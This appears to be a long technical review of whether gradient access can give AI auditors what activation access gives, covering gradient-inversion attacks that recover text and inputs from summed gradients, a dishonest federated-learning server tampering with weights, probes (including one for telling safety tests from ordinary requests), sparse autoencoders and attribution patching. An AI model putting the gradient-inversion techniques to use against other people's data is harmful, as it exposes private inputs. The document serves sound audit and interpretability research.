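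This gives the set of tokens but not how they combine into sentences. To find the sentences, Petrov and colleagues run candidate beginnings through the first block and test the results against the gradient in the second block. In left-to-right models, the vector at position i depends only on the first i tokens, so Petrov and colleagues can build each sentence one token at a time and drop a wrong beginning as soon as it fails the test.

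In one batch of 32 sentences (391 tokens), the test in the first block cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. The test in the second block then left only the 32 correct ones. The next table gives the percentage of words recovered from batches of film reviews.

| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2 (768 entries per vector) | LLaMa-2 7B (4,096 entries per vector) |
|---|---|---|
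| 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 98 | 100 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0 | 99.7 |

GPT-2 presumably fails at 64 reviews because the batch has at least about as many tokens as the vectors have entries. Every candidate then lies in or near the space that the gradient spans. Petrov and colleagues say that the attack weakens only gradually beyond this limit, but a fall from 98% to 2.8% when the batch doubles is not gradual. *SOMP* (2026) also describes the attack as unstable when the gradient approaches full rank. A later attack, *TIGER* (2026), adjusts the input vectors until they approach the space that the gradient spans, instead of testing candidates one by one.

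Both attacks require the embedding table and part of the model's weights, which an auditor doesn't have, and they recover the text, which the auditor wrote. The auditor wants the hidden vectors, but there is no short list of candidates for those beyond the first layer.

The first layer is an exception. Where its attention input depends only on the token, an auditor could collect these inputs in advance with prompts of one token each. The inputs X for a longer text are then known, and if they are independent, the errors follow from the summed gradient:

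Δ = GX(XᵀX)⁻¹

If the layer has no bias, the scale of each prompt's input is unknown, so the scale of each error in the longer text is unknown too.

### Known errors and tampered weights

The reverse calculation works as well. If the auditor knows the errors and they are independent, the inputs are

X = GᵀΔ(ΔᵀΔ)⁻¹

For a single token this is the formula with ‖δ‖² from the previous section.

*R-CONV* (Eltaras, Savino and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs images from the gradients of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image, so it reuses the same weights at many places, as a transformer does at many tokens. Even for one image, the gradient of each weight is therefore a sum, over those places, of an error times an input value. *R-CONV* first computes the errors by carrying them back from the last layer. Each gradient entry is then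 a linear equation in the unknown input values.

They illustrate this with a 3 × 3 image and 2 × 2 filters. The image has nine unknown values and each filter gives four equations, so three filters can be enough. They say that in some layers such attacks need less than 5% of the constraints that earlier analyses called for. But the method needs the later layers' weights to carry the errors back, so an auditor can't use it in the middle of a model.

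The unembedding matrix is different because the auditor can compute the errors from the model's output. With the probabilities at every position, the auditor can build the error matrix Δ and solve for all the final-layer hidden states at once, as long as the errors are linearly independent.

A custom loss makes this simpler. Suppose the auditor assigns a different token to each position, takes the logit of that token at that position, and adds these logits up. The error at each position is then 1 for its assigned token and 0 for the rest, so each assigned token's row of the gradient is the last hidden state at its position, with the right size and sign. One backward pass returns the last hidden states for the whole text, although the gradient is a sum. If the model uses the same matrix for the embedding table, the auditor should assign tokens that don't occur in the text.

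Gong and colleagues study a dishonest server in federated learning, which has much more power than an auditor because it sets the model's weights. They first show that the weighted averages are not enough to recover the inputs, since a layer with k outputs gives only k averages, while a batch of N examples has N unknown inputs and Nk unknown errors. Their attack therefore makes every row of the weight matrix the same, so that all units compute the same score for an example. It then uses the biases to give each unit a different threshold.

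Suppose two examples have scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and two units have thresholds of 0.5 and 0. Only the first example activates the first unit, so dividing that unit's row of the weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the first example's input. Both examples activate the second unit. If the first example has the same error at both units, which the attacker ensures by choosing the next layer's weights, subtracting the first unit's gradients from the second unit's leaves only the second example's contribution.

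After a further step that turns the recovered activations into images, the attack averaged 92 decibels on CIFAR-10 batches of 32 and 37 decibels on batches of 256. At 256, none of the four compared attacks that left the model unaltered produced recognisable images. An auditor can't set the weights, and changing them would mean auditing a different model.

### Queries that keep the tokens apart

Unlike the observers in these studies, an auditor chooses the text and the loss. The auditor can therefore avoid mixing examples by sending one text at a time, unless the interface requires a minimum batch size.

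If the text has only one token (T = 1), there is no mixing between tokens, and the gradient of each matrix is a single outer product or zero. The auditor can run each token in the vocabulary on its own and recover its inputs at most of the matrices in every block. But these are the inputs for tokens without context, and the query and key gradients are zero. Many systems also insert a token at the start of every text, so a one-token prompt may have two positions.

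For longer texts, the auditor can choose a loss that depends only on the logits at one position. In a left-to-right model, later positions can't affect this loss, so their backpropagated errors are zero. Earlier positions can affect it through attention, and how much this matters depends on the weight matrix.

Suppose the text has ten tokens and the loss depends on position 10. In the last block, position 10 uses its own query and its own MLP, and the output matrix acts only on its own mixture of values. The queries and MLP outputs of the other nine positions no longer reach the loss. The gradients of the query, output, MLP up and MLP down matrices are therefore single outer products, and the auditor can factor each of them. The key and value gradients mix up to ten tokens, because position 10 can draw on the keys and values of all ten. The value and key matrices have the same input as the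 query matrix, though, so the auditor can get this input at position 10 from the query gradient. Repeating the query with the loss at each position covers the text in ten backward passes. (Position 1 has no query gradient, but its value gradient is a single outer product.)

In every block below the last, the error is also nonzero at earlier positions. For example, the MLP's output at position 3 in the second-to-last block is part of the residual stream from which the last block computes the key and value at position 3. Attention at position 10 uses that key and value, so changing the MLP's output at position 3 changes the loss. The gradient of the MLP up matrix therefore has rank one in the last block and up to ten in the blocks below.

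An auditor can isolate a token with some context in every block by using a text with two positions. The first position can attend only to itself, so its query error is always zero, as in a prompt of one token. Only the second position has a query error, so the query gradient in every block is a single outer product, from which the auditor can find the direction of the attention input at that position. This also works for a single token after an automatically inserted one. The gradient of the up matrix still mixes both positions in the lower blocks.

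With longer texts, the auditor can compare a text with the same text minus its last token. The inputs at the earlier positions are the same in both, a fact Petrov and colleagues use to build sentences token by token. The longer text's inputs therefore span the same space as the shorter text's, plus at most one new direction. That direction gives, up to scale, the part of the last token's input that lies outside the shorter text's space. The part inside that space stays unknown, and it could be most of the vector if the tokens of a text have similar activations.

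These workarounds would be unnecessary if the server returned the inputs x_t and errors δ_t separately for each token. It already has both during the backward pass, before it multiplies them and sums the products. For an up matrix of the size used above, the vectors for 100 tokens have about 2 million entries in total, compared with 67 million in the summed gradient. The separate vectors take up less space than the gradient for texts of up to about 3,270 tokens, and the auditor can still compute the gradient from them. However, a developer who offered this would be giving direct access to activations and could not describe it as access to gradients alone.

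## Does gradient access give an auditor everything that activation access gives?

Gradient access doesn't give an auditor quite everything that activation access gives. If the server returns a separate gradient for each token, the auditor gets the input of every weight matrix, which covers most of what auditors read activations for. The length of the residual stream vector, the query and key vectors, and the attention weights are missing or present only indirectly. The auditor also can't change an activation and rerun the model. If the server returns one summed gradient per text, the auditor usually can't recover individual tokens' activations below the last block.

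### What each matrix's gradient reveals

A layer input appears in the gradient only if some weight matrix multiplies it and the backpropagated error at that matrix's output is not zero. If the loss depends only on the logits at position t, the error is zero at every later position, so the layer inputs at those positions don't appear in the gradient. The table shows what the auditor can learn about the positions up to t.

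| Matrix | Activation in the gradient | Related activations not directly in it | Further positions with zero error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Normalised residual stream before attention | Query vector, residual stream's length | Position 1; in the last block, all except t |
| Key | The same | Key vector, residual stream's length | Position 1 if t = 1 |
| Value | The same | Value vector, attention weights | None |
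| Output | Combined outputs of the attention heads | What attention adds to the residual stream | In the last block, all except t |
| MLP up | Normalised residual stream after attention | Hidden units before the activation function, residual stream's length | In the last block, all except t |
| MLP down | Hidden units after the activation function | What the MLP adds to the residual stream | In the last block, all except t |
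| Unembedding | Last hidden state | Length of the final residual stream | All except t |

Katz and colleagues tested how often errors vanish in practice. They ran 100 prompts through GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, computing the loss on the token that follows each prompt. In every block except the last, the rank of the up matrix's gradient equalled the number of tokens in more than 98.5% of cases, so a loss at the final position nearly always left some error at every earlier token in those blocks. In the last block the rank was one.

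However, many of those errors are small. For the six tokens of "Lionel Messi plays for", the error vectors at one of GPT-2 medium's down matrices had lengths from 0.026 to 0.165. In a summed gradient, rounding of the larger contributions can hide the smallest ones, a problem that separate gradients avoid.

### The length of the residual stream

The residual vectors (3, 4) and (300, 400) look the same after normalisation, so the auditor can't use the layer inputs to tell them apart. Such differences in length occur in language models. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) studies "massive activations", which make the residual vectors of a few tokens, mostly the first, extremely long.

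Attention and the MLP work on normalised inputs, so the computation inside a block depends mainly on the direction of the residual stream vector. The auditor can therefore see what the next block works with, but not how much each block changes the stream. A contribution of length 10 can completely change the direction of a vector of length 5 but barely affects one of length 500. The auditor also can't see the contribution itself, because it is the output of a weight matrix and no other matrix takes it as input on its own.

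The length of the residual vector does affect the errors. Chen and colleagues prove that backpropagation through RMSNorm multiplies the size of the error by at most the largest gain divided by the root mean square of the residual vector, so the error that comes out tends to be smaller when the vector is longer. The auditor can calculate this outgoing error in a given block by subtracting the output matrix's error from the previous block's down-matrix error. But the error that goes into the step depends on the query, key and value weights, so the auditor can't measure the reduction and use it to work out the length.

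### Queries, keys and attention weights

Although these quantities are missing from the layer inputs, they help to determine the errors. For one attention head of width D, let a_tj be the weight that position t gives to position j, and let q, k and v be the query, key and value vectors. The head's output at position t is o_t, the sum of the values v_j weighted by a_tj. Let e_t be the derivative of the loss with respect to o_t. The derivative with respect to the raw attention score between t and j is then

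r_tj = a_tj (e_t·v_j − e_t·o_t)

and the errors are

- query at position t: (1/√D) Σ_j r_tj k_j
- key at position j: (1/√D) Σ_t r_tj q_t
- value at position j: Σ_t a_tj e_t

*Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) derives these errors for GPT models, and *TurboPairFormer* (2026), on training protein-folding models, gives equivalent formulas for its own attention layers.

In the last block, an auditor with separate errors for each token can recover the attention weights. If the loss depends on position t alone, e_t is the only nonzero term, so the value error at position j is a_tj e_t. The attention weights add up to 1, so the value errors add up to e_t. Suppose three positions have value errors of (0.6, −0.3), (0.2, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.1). Their sum is (1, −0.5), so the attention weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The key errors are all multiples of the query vector q_t, so they reveal its direction.

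The auditor has to do this for each head separately, which is possible because, as Katz and Wolf note, the gradient of the full matrix is the heads' gradients side by side. Two common designs complicate the calculation. Some models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, and the auditor must undo the rotation. In others, several query heads share one key and value head, so the key and value errors are sums of those query heads' contributions.

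A summed gradient also contains information about attention in the last block. One head's part of the value gradient is e_t times the attention-weighted average of the layer inputs. If the value matrix has a bias, dividing by the bias gradient gives that average exactly. If the inputs are linearly independent, an auditor who already knows them can then solve for the attention weights. Below the last block, e_t is nonzero at several positions, and the summed gradient mixes their contributions. The auditor would need the output matrix's weights to calculate each e_t.

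Keys are harder to recover. For any position t, the numbers r_tj add up to zero, so the query error contains only differences between keys. With two positions, the query error is a multiple of k_2 − k_1. In a model that doesn't rotate its keys, adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the auditor can't recover the part that all keys share, whatever the loss. Activation access would show that part. For the same reason, a key bias in such a model always has a gradient of zero, so the auditor can't use that gradient to determine the scale of the layer input.

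Activation access may not include attention weights either. *FlashAttention* (2022) describes a way to compute attention and its gradients without keeping the full matrix of attention weights in memory. A server that uses it would have to do extra work to return the attention weights.

### Texts of one token

For a text of one token, the two terms in the formula for r cancel, so the query and key gradients are zero. The auditor can still get the layer input from the value gradient, but learns nothing about the query and key vectors. An interface that returned every activation would show those vectors.

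In longer texts, query and key errors can come close to zero. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) traces vanishing query and key gradients to the softmax. With two positions and attention weights a and 1 − a, the size of r is a(1 − a) times the difference between e·v_1 and e·v_2. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the weights are equal and 0.0099 when one of them is 0.99, about 25 times smaller. Very uneven weights are common because many heads attend heavily to the first token. But all heads in a block share the same layer input, so the auditor needs only one head with a usable error.

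The value gradient is the better choice for the first token in particular. Chen and colleagues measured the derivative of the loss with respect to the normalised attention input in several open-weight models. This derivative was typically 10 to 100 times as large at the first token as its average over the next 31 tokens, and most of the excess came through the values and keys. The first token's input should therefore be easy to recover from a separate value gradient, but its large contribution to a summed gradient might make the other tokens harder to recover.

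### Positions after the loss

An auditor who reads activations can see every position in the text, whatever the loss. With gradients, the auditor has to choose a loss that depends on the positions they want to inspect. For example, the gradient of a loss at position 10 of a 100-token text gives no information about the last 90 positions.

A loss at position 100 reaches the whole text through attention, but the table shows that most matrices in the last block get no gradient from earlier positions. The auditor can cover those positions by including the logits at every position in the loss. *DAGER* relies on a similar condition to recover text, and its attack works even with unusual losses that meet this condition. When the loss was just the overall size of the model's final vectors, the attack still scored above 99% on word overlap for batches of 16 film reviews.

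When gradients are summed over tokens, spreading the loss over more positions makes more activations visible, but the auditor then finds them harder to separate because the sum contains more vectors. Separate gradients for each token avoid this trade-off.

An auditor with activation access could record activations while the model generates a reply, but an auditor with only gradient access must send the finished reply back as input. This is impossible if the developer hides part of the reply, such as the model's reasoning. The auditor must also choose a loss that includes the last token's logits. The usual next-token loss uses the last token only as a target, not as an input, so the gradient doesn't include its activations.

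### Reading without intervening

Some audits require changing activations, which an auditor cannot do through an interface that only returns gradients. In activation patching, the auditor records an activation from one run, inserts it into a run on another text and checks how the output changes. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour.

Read-only access to activations has the same limitation, so an auditor who swapped it for gradients would lose nothing in this respect. Definitions of access levels often fail to separate reading activations from changing them. Charnock and colleagues reserve the ability to "view and change" internal states for white-box access and list only observing activations under grey-box access. Yet they also count latent-space attacks, which alter activations, among the benefits of grey-box access. Tlaie and Farrell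 place both sparse autoencoders and steering vectors in the grey-box range, though an auditor can train a sparse autoencoder on recorded activations but must change activations to steer a model.

### Four grades of access

The table compares four levels of detail at which an interface could return internal information. The sizes are for a text of 100 tokens and one block of the transformer used in earlier examples (d = 4,096, with an MLP four times as wide).

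| What the server returns | Numbers per block |
|---|---|
| Token-level factors: each matrix's layer input and error vector, for every token | 6.6 million |
| Sequence gradient: one summed gradient per matrix | 201 million |
| Batch average: the average gradient over several texts | 201 million for the whole batch |
| Residual-stream activations: the vectors before and after attention, not normalised | 0.8 million |

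An auditor with the token-level factors can compute each sequence gradient by multiplying each pair and adding the results, then average the sequence gradients to get the batch average. The auditor generally can't reverse these steps, because sums don't determine the individual vectors.

Batch averaging protects little if the auditor can choose the whole batch. If the auditor fills the batch with copies of one text, the average is that text's gradient. If the server rejects duplicates, the auditor can swap one text for another between two batches, and the change in the average gives the difference between their gradients. Averaging hides more if the server adds texts of its own. *SOMP* recovers text from averaged gradients. It relies on each attention head having a separate part of the gradient, which holds for any number of texts.

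Residual-stream activations don't contain the other grades of access and can't be derived from them. They include the lengths that the factors lack, and an auditor can subtract successive vectors to find what each block added. But they don't include the head outputs, the MLP's hidden units or the errors. A developer who returned token-level factors could supply the missing lengths by adding two numbers per token per block to the factors' 65,536. The auditor could then reconstruct the residual stream, except for the fixed gains if the developer keeps those secret.

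An auditor can factor each token's gradient into a layer input and an error vector. Access to a separate gradient for each token is therefore equivalent to access to both vectors, except that their relative scale is undetermined in a layer without a bias.

Activations alone do not determine the errors. Suppose a model's last hidden vector is (1, 1) and its output is the dot product of that vector with a weight vector w. The output is 2 whether w is (1, 1) or (2, 0), so all the activations are the same in both cases. But the derivative of the output with respect to the hidden vector is w, so the two models have different errors. An auditor who knows the weights can calculate the errors by backpropagation. An auditor who records activations on enough texts could estimate w first, but that would be weight recovery.

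The auditor could also find the errors by changing activations slightly and measuring the effect on the loss. One error vector in the residual stream has 4,096 entries, so finding it takes 4,096 forward passes, plus one with no change. Covering 100 tokens at two places in each of 32 blocks would take about 26 million passes. Backpropagation computes all these errors in one backward pass.

### Training a probe

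A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether the model is lying, from an activation vector. Token-level factors can replace activations almost completely for probing. The probe would use normalised vectors, so the auditor would lose only a signal that depended on the length of the residual stream vector.

The extra data is modest. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, auditors did well with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. If the probe uses one vector of 4,096 numbers per transcript and each number takes two bytes, the activations take up 0.8 megabytes. The factors of the query matrix's gradient also include an error vector of the same size, which doubles the total to 1.6 megabytes.

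Sequence gradients are a poor substitute for activations. The query gradient has 4,096² entries, so storing it for 100 transcripts would take 3.4 gigabytes. The auditor could use sequence gradients for the last block, but in earlier blocks would get mixtures of many tokens. A probe trained on these mixtures, or on the gradients themselves, might still work, but it would be learning from a different kind of data.

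### Fitting a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each activation vector using only a few of them. Researchers then look for features with a recognisable meaning. Tlaie and Farrell consider this one of the most promising interpretability techniques and note that it has worked on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

Token-level factors are again enough, because the method needs only the individual vectors. The cost of the unwanted errors depends on the matrix. Suppose the auditor wants 100 million vectors from one block:

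| Vectors to study | Activations alone | With the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised residual stream before attention, from the query matrix | 0.8 terabytes | 1.6 terabytes |
| Normalised residual stream after attention, from the MLP up matrix | 0.8 terabytes | 4.1 terabytes |
| MLP hidden units, from the MLP down matrix | 3.3 terabytes | 4.1 terabytes |

Summed gradients are poorly suited to training a sparse autoencoder, which assumes that each vector contains only a few features. A gradient summed over 100 tokens could contain the features of all of them. Two-token texts would avoid the mixing, but 100 million of their query gradients would take up 3.4 petabytes, about 4,000 times as much as the activations. An autoencoder trained on such short texts would also miss any feature that appears only after a longer passage, such as one for a change of topic.

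### Activation patching

Neither gradients nor recorded activations can replace activation patching, because the server has to run the model with the patched activations. The auditor may need only one number from each run, such as the difference between two logits. Testing 100 positions at one place in the model would then take 100 runs and return 100 numbers.

Tlaie and Farrell list an approximation that takes less compute, called attribution patching. It requires no intervention and multiplies the planned change in an activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. But the activation and the derivative must come from the same point in the model. The gradient of a single weight matrix gives the activation at the matrix's input and the derivative at its output, so the auditor would need the weights to connect them.

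The auditor can get around this by combining gradients from neighbouring matrices. The output matrix's error is the derivative with respect to the residual stream after attention, and the up matrix's input is that stream after normalisation. If the gains are known or merged into the weights, the auditor lacks only the length of the residual vector. The auditor can then estimate the effect of changing the vector's direction, up to an unknown positive factor for each position. If the developer also returned the lengths, the auditor could estimate the full effect.

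For 100 tokens at one place in the model, attribution patching requires two sets of activations and one set of derivatives, or about 2.5 megabytes. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but the result holds only for small changes. If a head gives 99% of its attention to one token, the derivative through the attention scores may be close to zero, even though replacing a key could move the attention to another token. Attribution patching would miss this effect, but running the patched model would show it.

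## What do the backpropagated errors add for an auditor?

Layer inputs show an auditor what a model has computed, and error vectors show how much the answer depends on it. With both, the auditor can estimate how changing an activation would affect the answer, without running the model again. The estimates are often poor for large changes, and much of the research on interpreting error vectors used small or old models.

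### What an error vector means

Each entry of δ is the rate at which the loss changes with the corresponding entry of the layer's output, so a small change to the output changes the loss by the dot product of that change with δ. The loss therefore falls fastest along −δ, and a small step at right angles to δ barely changes it.

Suppose a probe has found a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes safety tests from ordinary requests. The model's answers may still not depend on this direction. To check, the auditor can use the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" as the loss and take the error at an MLP down matrix. The block adds that matrix's output to the residual stream, so the error there is also the derivative of the loss with respect to the stream.

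If the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the error is (0.5, −1), their dot product is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. Moving the stream a small distance along the direction would lower the "yes" minus "no" score by half that distance. If the error were (0.8, −0.6), the dot product would be zero and a small move would barely change the score, even if the probe worked well, though a larger move could still change the answer.

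### Attribution patching

Attribution patching applies the same idea to the difference between an activation on two texts:

estimated effect = (a_corrupt − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a

Here a_clean is the activation on the text under study, and a_corrupt is the activation on a contrasting text, such as the same sentence with a different name in it. The derivative comes from the clean run, and L can be any score the auditor chooses.

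Suppose a_clean is (1, 2), a_corrupt is (3, 1) and the derivative is (0.5, −1). The difference between the activations is (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. The first entry changed twice as much as the second, but each contributes 1 to the effect. An auditor who compared only the activations would probably overrate the first entry.

Because it costs less than exact patching, Tlaie and Farrell consider attribution patching ideal for iterative debugging during an evaluation.

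*Weight Patching* (2026) extends the approximation to weights. It multiplies the weight gradient by the change in weights between a base model and a fine-tuned version to estimate how much each component's new weights contribute to a behaviour. An auditor has the gradient but not the weight change, so the developer would have to do the multiplication. The paper uses these estimates only to select candidate components and bases its conclusions on exact patching.

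### When the estimate misleads

The formula treats L as a linear function of the activation, which is badly wrong for a head that gives almost all its attention to one token. Suppose there are two positions, and the first has a raw score 5 higher than the second. Its attention weight is then 0.993, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the score difference is only 0.0066. If a patch changes the difference from 5 to −5, the weight falls by 0.987, but the linear estimate is a fall of 0.066, about 15 times too small.

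*AtP* (2024) found many false negatives of this kind, especially among queries and keys. It addresses them by recalculating the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and using the linear approximation only for the rest of the model. The recalculation needs the queries, keys and attention weights, so an auditor with only weight gradients would usually have to ask the server to do it.

The estimate can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between a model's components. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates appeared to be about twice the true effects, based on the line of best fit. For one connection the paper examined closely, the effect levelled off as the activation approached its corrupted value, so the slope at the start gave too large an estimate.

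Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a formula for the error of the estimate. Let u be the change in the activation, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to that activation. Then

true effect − estimated effect = ½ uᵀHu + remainder

For smooth networks, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the length of u, so the first term dominates when the change is small. Zhang and Wang divide the size of that term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score. In the example above, the estimate was 2. If uᵀHu were −3, the corrected estimate would be 0.5 and the score would be 0.75, so the original estimate could be badly wrong.

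They found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component, not from the component's activation function. The two curvatures differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting for the activation function alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Their own method, with the change split into five steps, cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

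An auditor can't calculate uᵀHu from ordinary gradients. The server has to differentiate a second time to compute it, but the result is a single number per component, so it would add little to what the developer returns.

Patching a few components exactly may also be enough. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2. If the same components cause large errors on many texts, a developer could patch those exactly and the auditor could estimate the rest.

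### Reading errors as tokens

The logit lens is a way to interpret an intermediate vector in a language model. It applies the model's last normalisation and unembedding matrix to the vector, as if it were the last hidden state, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Katz and colleagues applied the logit lens to error vectors.

Their reasoning starts at the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. Backpropagation through this matrix adds up all the rows, each multiplied by the derivative for its token. In the earlier example with three tokens, the derivatives were 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, so the error sent back is

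0.7w₁ − 0.8w₂ + 0.1w₃

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the rows. The target token is the only one with a negative coefficient. The residual stream carries this vector back to every block, so Katz and colleagues expected the target to appear at the bottom of the logit lens's list.

They used the 100 CounterFact prompts from their rank measurements. CounterFact pairs factual statements with false answers. Each gradient is a sum over tokens, so they could study one vector per token instead of, for example, the 4,096 neurons in each MLP gradient of GPT-2 medium.

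When the logit lens was applied to the down matrices' errors at the last token, the target ranked among the least probable tokens in most layers of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The pattern was weaker in the first few layers, where the logit lens also works poorly on ordinary activations. With the prompt "Eddy Cue is employed by" and the target "BBC", Llama 2's original answer, "Apple", often appeared at the top of the ranking. This fits the algebra, since a token to which the model assigns a high probability has a large positive coefficient.

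Not every large error was readable. In one layer of GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" and the target "Paris", the errors at "Messi" and "for" were equally long. The error at "for" had "Paris" at the bottom of its list, but the error at "Messi" had only word fragments such as "igmat".

These readings would tell an auditor little. The auditor chose the target and can see the model's original answer, so they would already expect to find "BBC" and "Apple" in the errors. The method also requires the unembedding matrix, which the auditor doesn't have and could get only by recovering the model's weights.

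The lengths of the errors may be more useful, and the auditor can measure them without any weights if the server returns separate errors for each token. In GPT-2 XL, the largest errors at the down matrices were at the tokens naming the subject in the early layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. Most others were close to zero. An auditor could use this pattern to decide which activations to study or ask the developer to patch.

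### How an update stores a fact

Katz and colleagues also use the two vectors to explain how training changes an MLP. Suppose the developer subtracts η times the gradient from a weight matrix, where η is a small positive number, and then runs the layer on the same input. The new output is

(W − ηδxᵀ)x = Wx − η‖x‖²δ

With x = (1, 2, −1), δ = (0.5, −1) and η = 0.1, the output changes by −0.1 × 6 × (0.5, −1) = (−0.3, 0.6), where 6 is ‖x‖². The update moves the output in the direction that lowers the loss, and further for inputs with a larger norm.

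Katz and colleagues call the process "imprint and shift". The imprint happens in the up matrix, where the update adds a multiple of x to each hidden unit's weights, or subtracts one, and so changes how strongly the unit responds to similar inputs. The shift happens in the down matrix, where the update moves the output along −δ, which they found to resemble the target token's vector.

They tested the account by editing GPT-2 XL without a backward pass. They ran the prompt once, took the last token's input to one down matrix, and used the target token's unembedding vector in place of −δ. The update was the outer product of these two vectors, times a learning rate. The table compares this "forward pass shift" with ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer and three published editing methods, on 1,000 CounterFact facts edited one at a time.

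| Method | New answer to the edited prompt (%) | New answer to paraphrases (%) | Accuracy on related prompts that should not change (%) | Perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| Forward pass shift | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 93.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 | 103.4 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 93.6 |
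| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 95.0 |

The approximation worked about as well as fine-tuning, which supports the claim that the last token's error consists largely of the target's vector. But it nearly halved accuracy on related prompts, so it changed more than the intended fact. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have distinguished editing a fact from pushing the output towards a word. They also chose the layer and learning rate after trying several, and their derivations leave out normalisation and biases.

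### Errors inside attention

For one attention head, the derivatives r_tj of the loss with respect to the raw attention scores form a matrix, which Katz and Wolf call Reversed Attention. A negative r_tj means that more attention from position t to position j would lower the loss.

In one example, GPT-2 XL received the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of" with the target "Florence". Of the model's 1,200 attention heads, the one with the largest Reversed Attention matrix had entries that favoured more attention to "Italy" and less to "France". Ordinary attention weights, which are often concentrated on the first token, can be harder to interpret.

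Katz and Wolf then tested whether the size of a head's matrix shows how much the head matters. They switched off all the heads, then switched them back on in order of importance, measuring accuracy as they went. They compared four ways of ordering the heads on 21 simple tasks, three of which appear here for GPT-2 XL. A higher score means accuracy recovered with fewer heads. Causal mediation patches each head in turn and measures the effect.

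| Task and number of worked examples in the prompt | Random order | Ordinary attention | Causal mediation | Reversed Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a country's capital, five examples | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Giving an antonym, five examples | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Choosing the middle of three words, one example | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Reversed Attention did well when the model could do the task, but causal mediation was often better when the model had only one example and struggled. Reversed Attention also needed much less compute, since it takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt instead of a forward pass for each head. On these tasks, ranking heads by the size of their ordinary attention weights did worse than chance, so the backward pass added information that those weights lacked. But attention weights are a weak baseline, and a ranking based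 on other activations might do better.

In a further experiment, Katz and Wolf added the average Reversed Attention matrix for a task to each head's attention weights. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 0% to 94% at capitalising words, but only to 8% on antonyms. The prompts all had to have the same length and format, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

An auditor can't generally calculate Reversed Attention from weight gradients, because it depends on the value vectors and the output matrix's weights. The lengths of each head's query and key errors might be a substitute. They are close to zero when the head's Reversed Attention is, but they also depend on the lengths of the keys and queries, so they could give a different ranking of the heads.

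### What the unembedding matrix removes

A language model's vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while its last hidden state has a few thousand entries. Backpropagation through the unembedding matrix therefore compresses an error with one entry per vocabulary token into a much shorter vector, and many different errors produce the same vector.

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured how much of the error this step removes, using 10,000 web documents and models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. They split each error into a part that reaches the hidden state and a perpendicular part that the matrix turns into zero. The perpendicular part was 95–99% as long as the whole error.

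The surviving part of the error is perpendicular to the lost part, which is 95–99% as long as the whole error. By Pythagoras's theorem, the surviving part is therefore about 14–31% as long as the whole. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, says that only 1–5% survives, but that doesn't follow from the length of the lost part. The 14–31% range agrees with the cosine similarity between the surviving part and the full error, which Godey and Artzi found to be mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

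The errors in lower layers are still exact derivatives of the loss. The missing part describes changes to the logits that no small change to the hidden state could produce. It therefore does not affect how the loss responds to an activation, and its absence does not make attribution patching less accurate.

The lost information does matter when translating errors back into tokens. Suppose the unembedding matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), so that the second and third tokens share a vector, and the error at the logits is again (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Backpropagation gives (0.7, −0.7) at the hidden state. Multiplying the matrix by this vector to return to tokens gives (0.7, −0.7, −0.7). The third token now looks like a second target, although raising its logit would have increased the training loss.

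Godey and Artzi show something similar in GPT-2. When the target was "May", in a sentence about a date of birth, the surviving signal also favoured other months, "Maya", and "Might" and "Must", which are modal verbs like "may". When the target was "1907", the signal also favoured nearby years and some unrelated fragments such as "metry". The target always had the strongest coefficient.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the target's coefficient stayed negative, but a larger share of the signal went to tokens that the model considered unlikely. An auditor using Katz and colleagues' projection should therefore be cautious about related words lower in the list, because they may reflect similar token vectors rather than anything about the prompt.

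Godey and Artzi also argue that the compression slows training. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters, varying the rank of the last layer. The model with rank 4,096 needed about one-sixteenth as much text as the model with rank 32 to reach the same loss.

Murugan objects that lowering a layer's rank changes the forward pass as well as the backward signal. Halving the rank of the backward signal alone raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.18 for halving the rank of the layer itself. The model had only 2.26 million parameters, so this result doesn't settle the question for large models.

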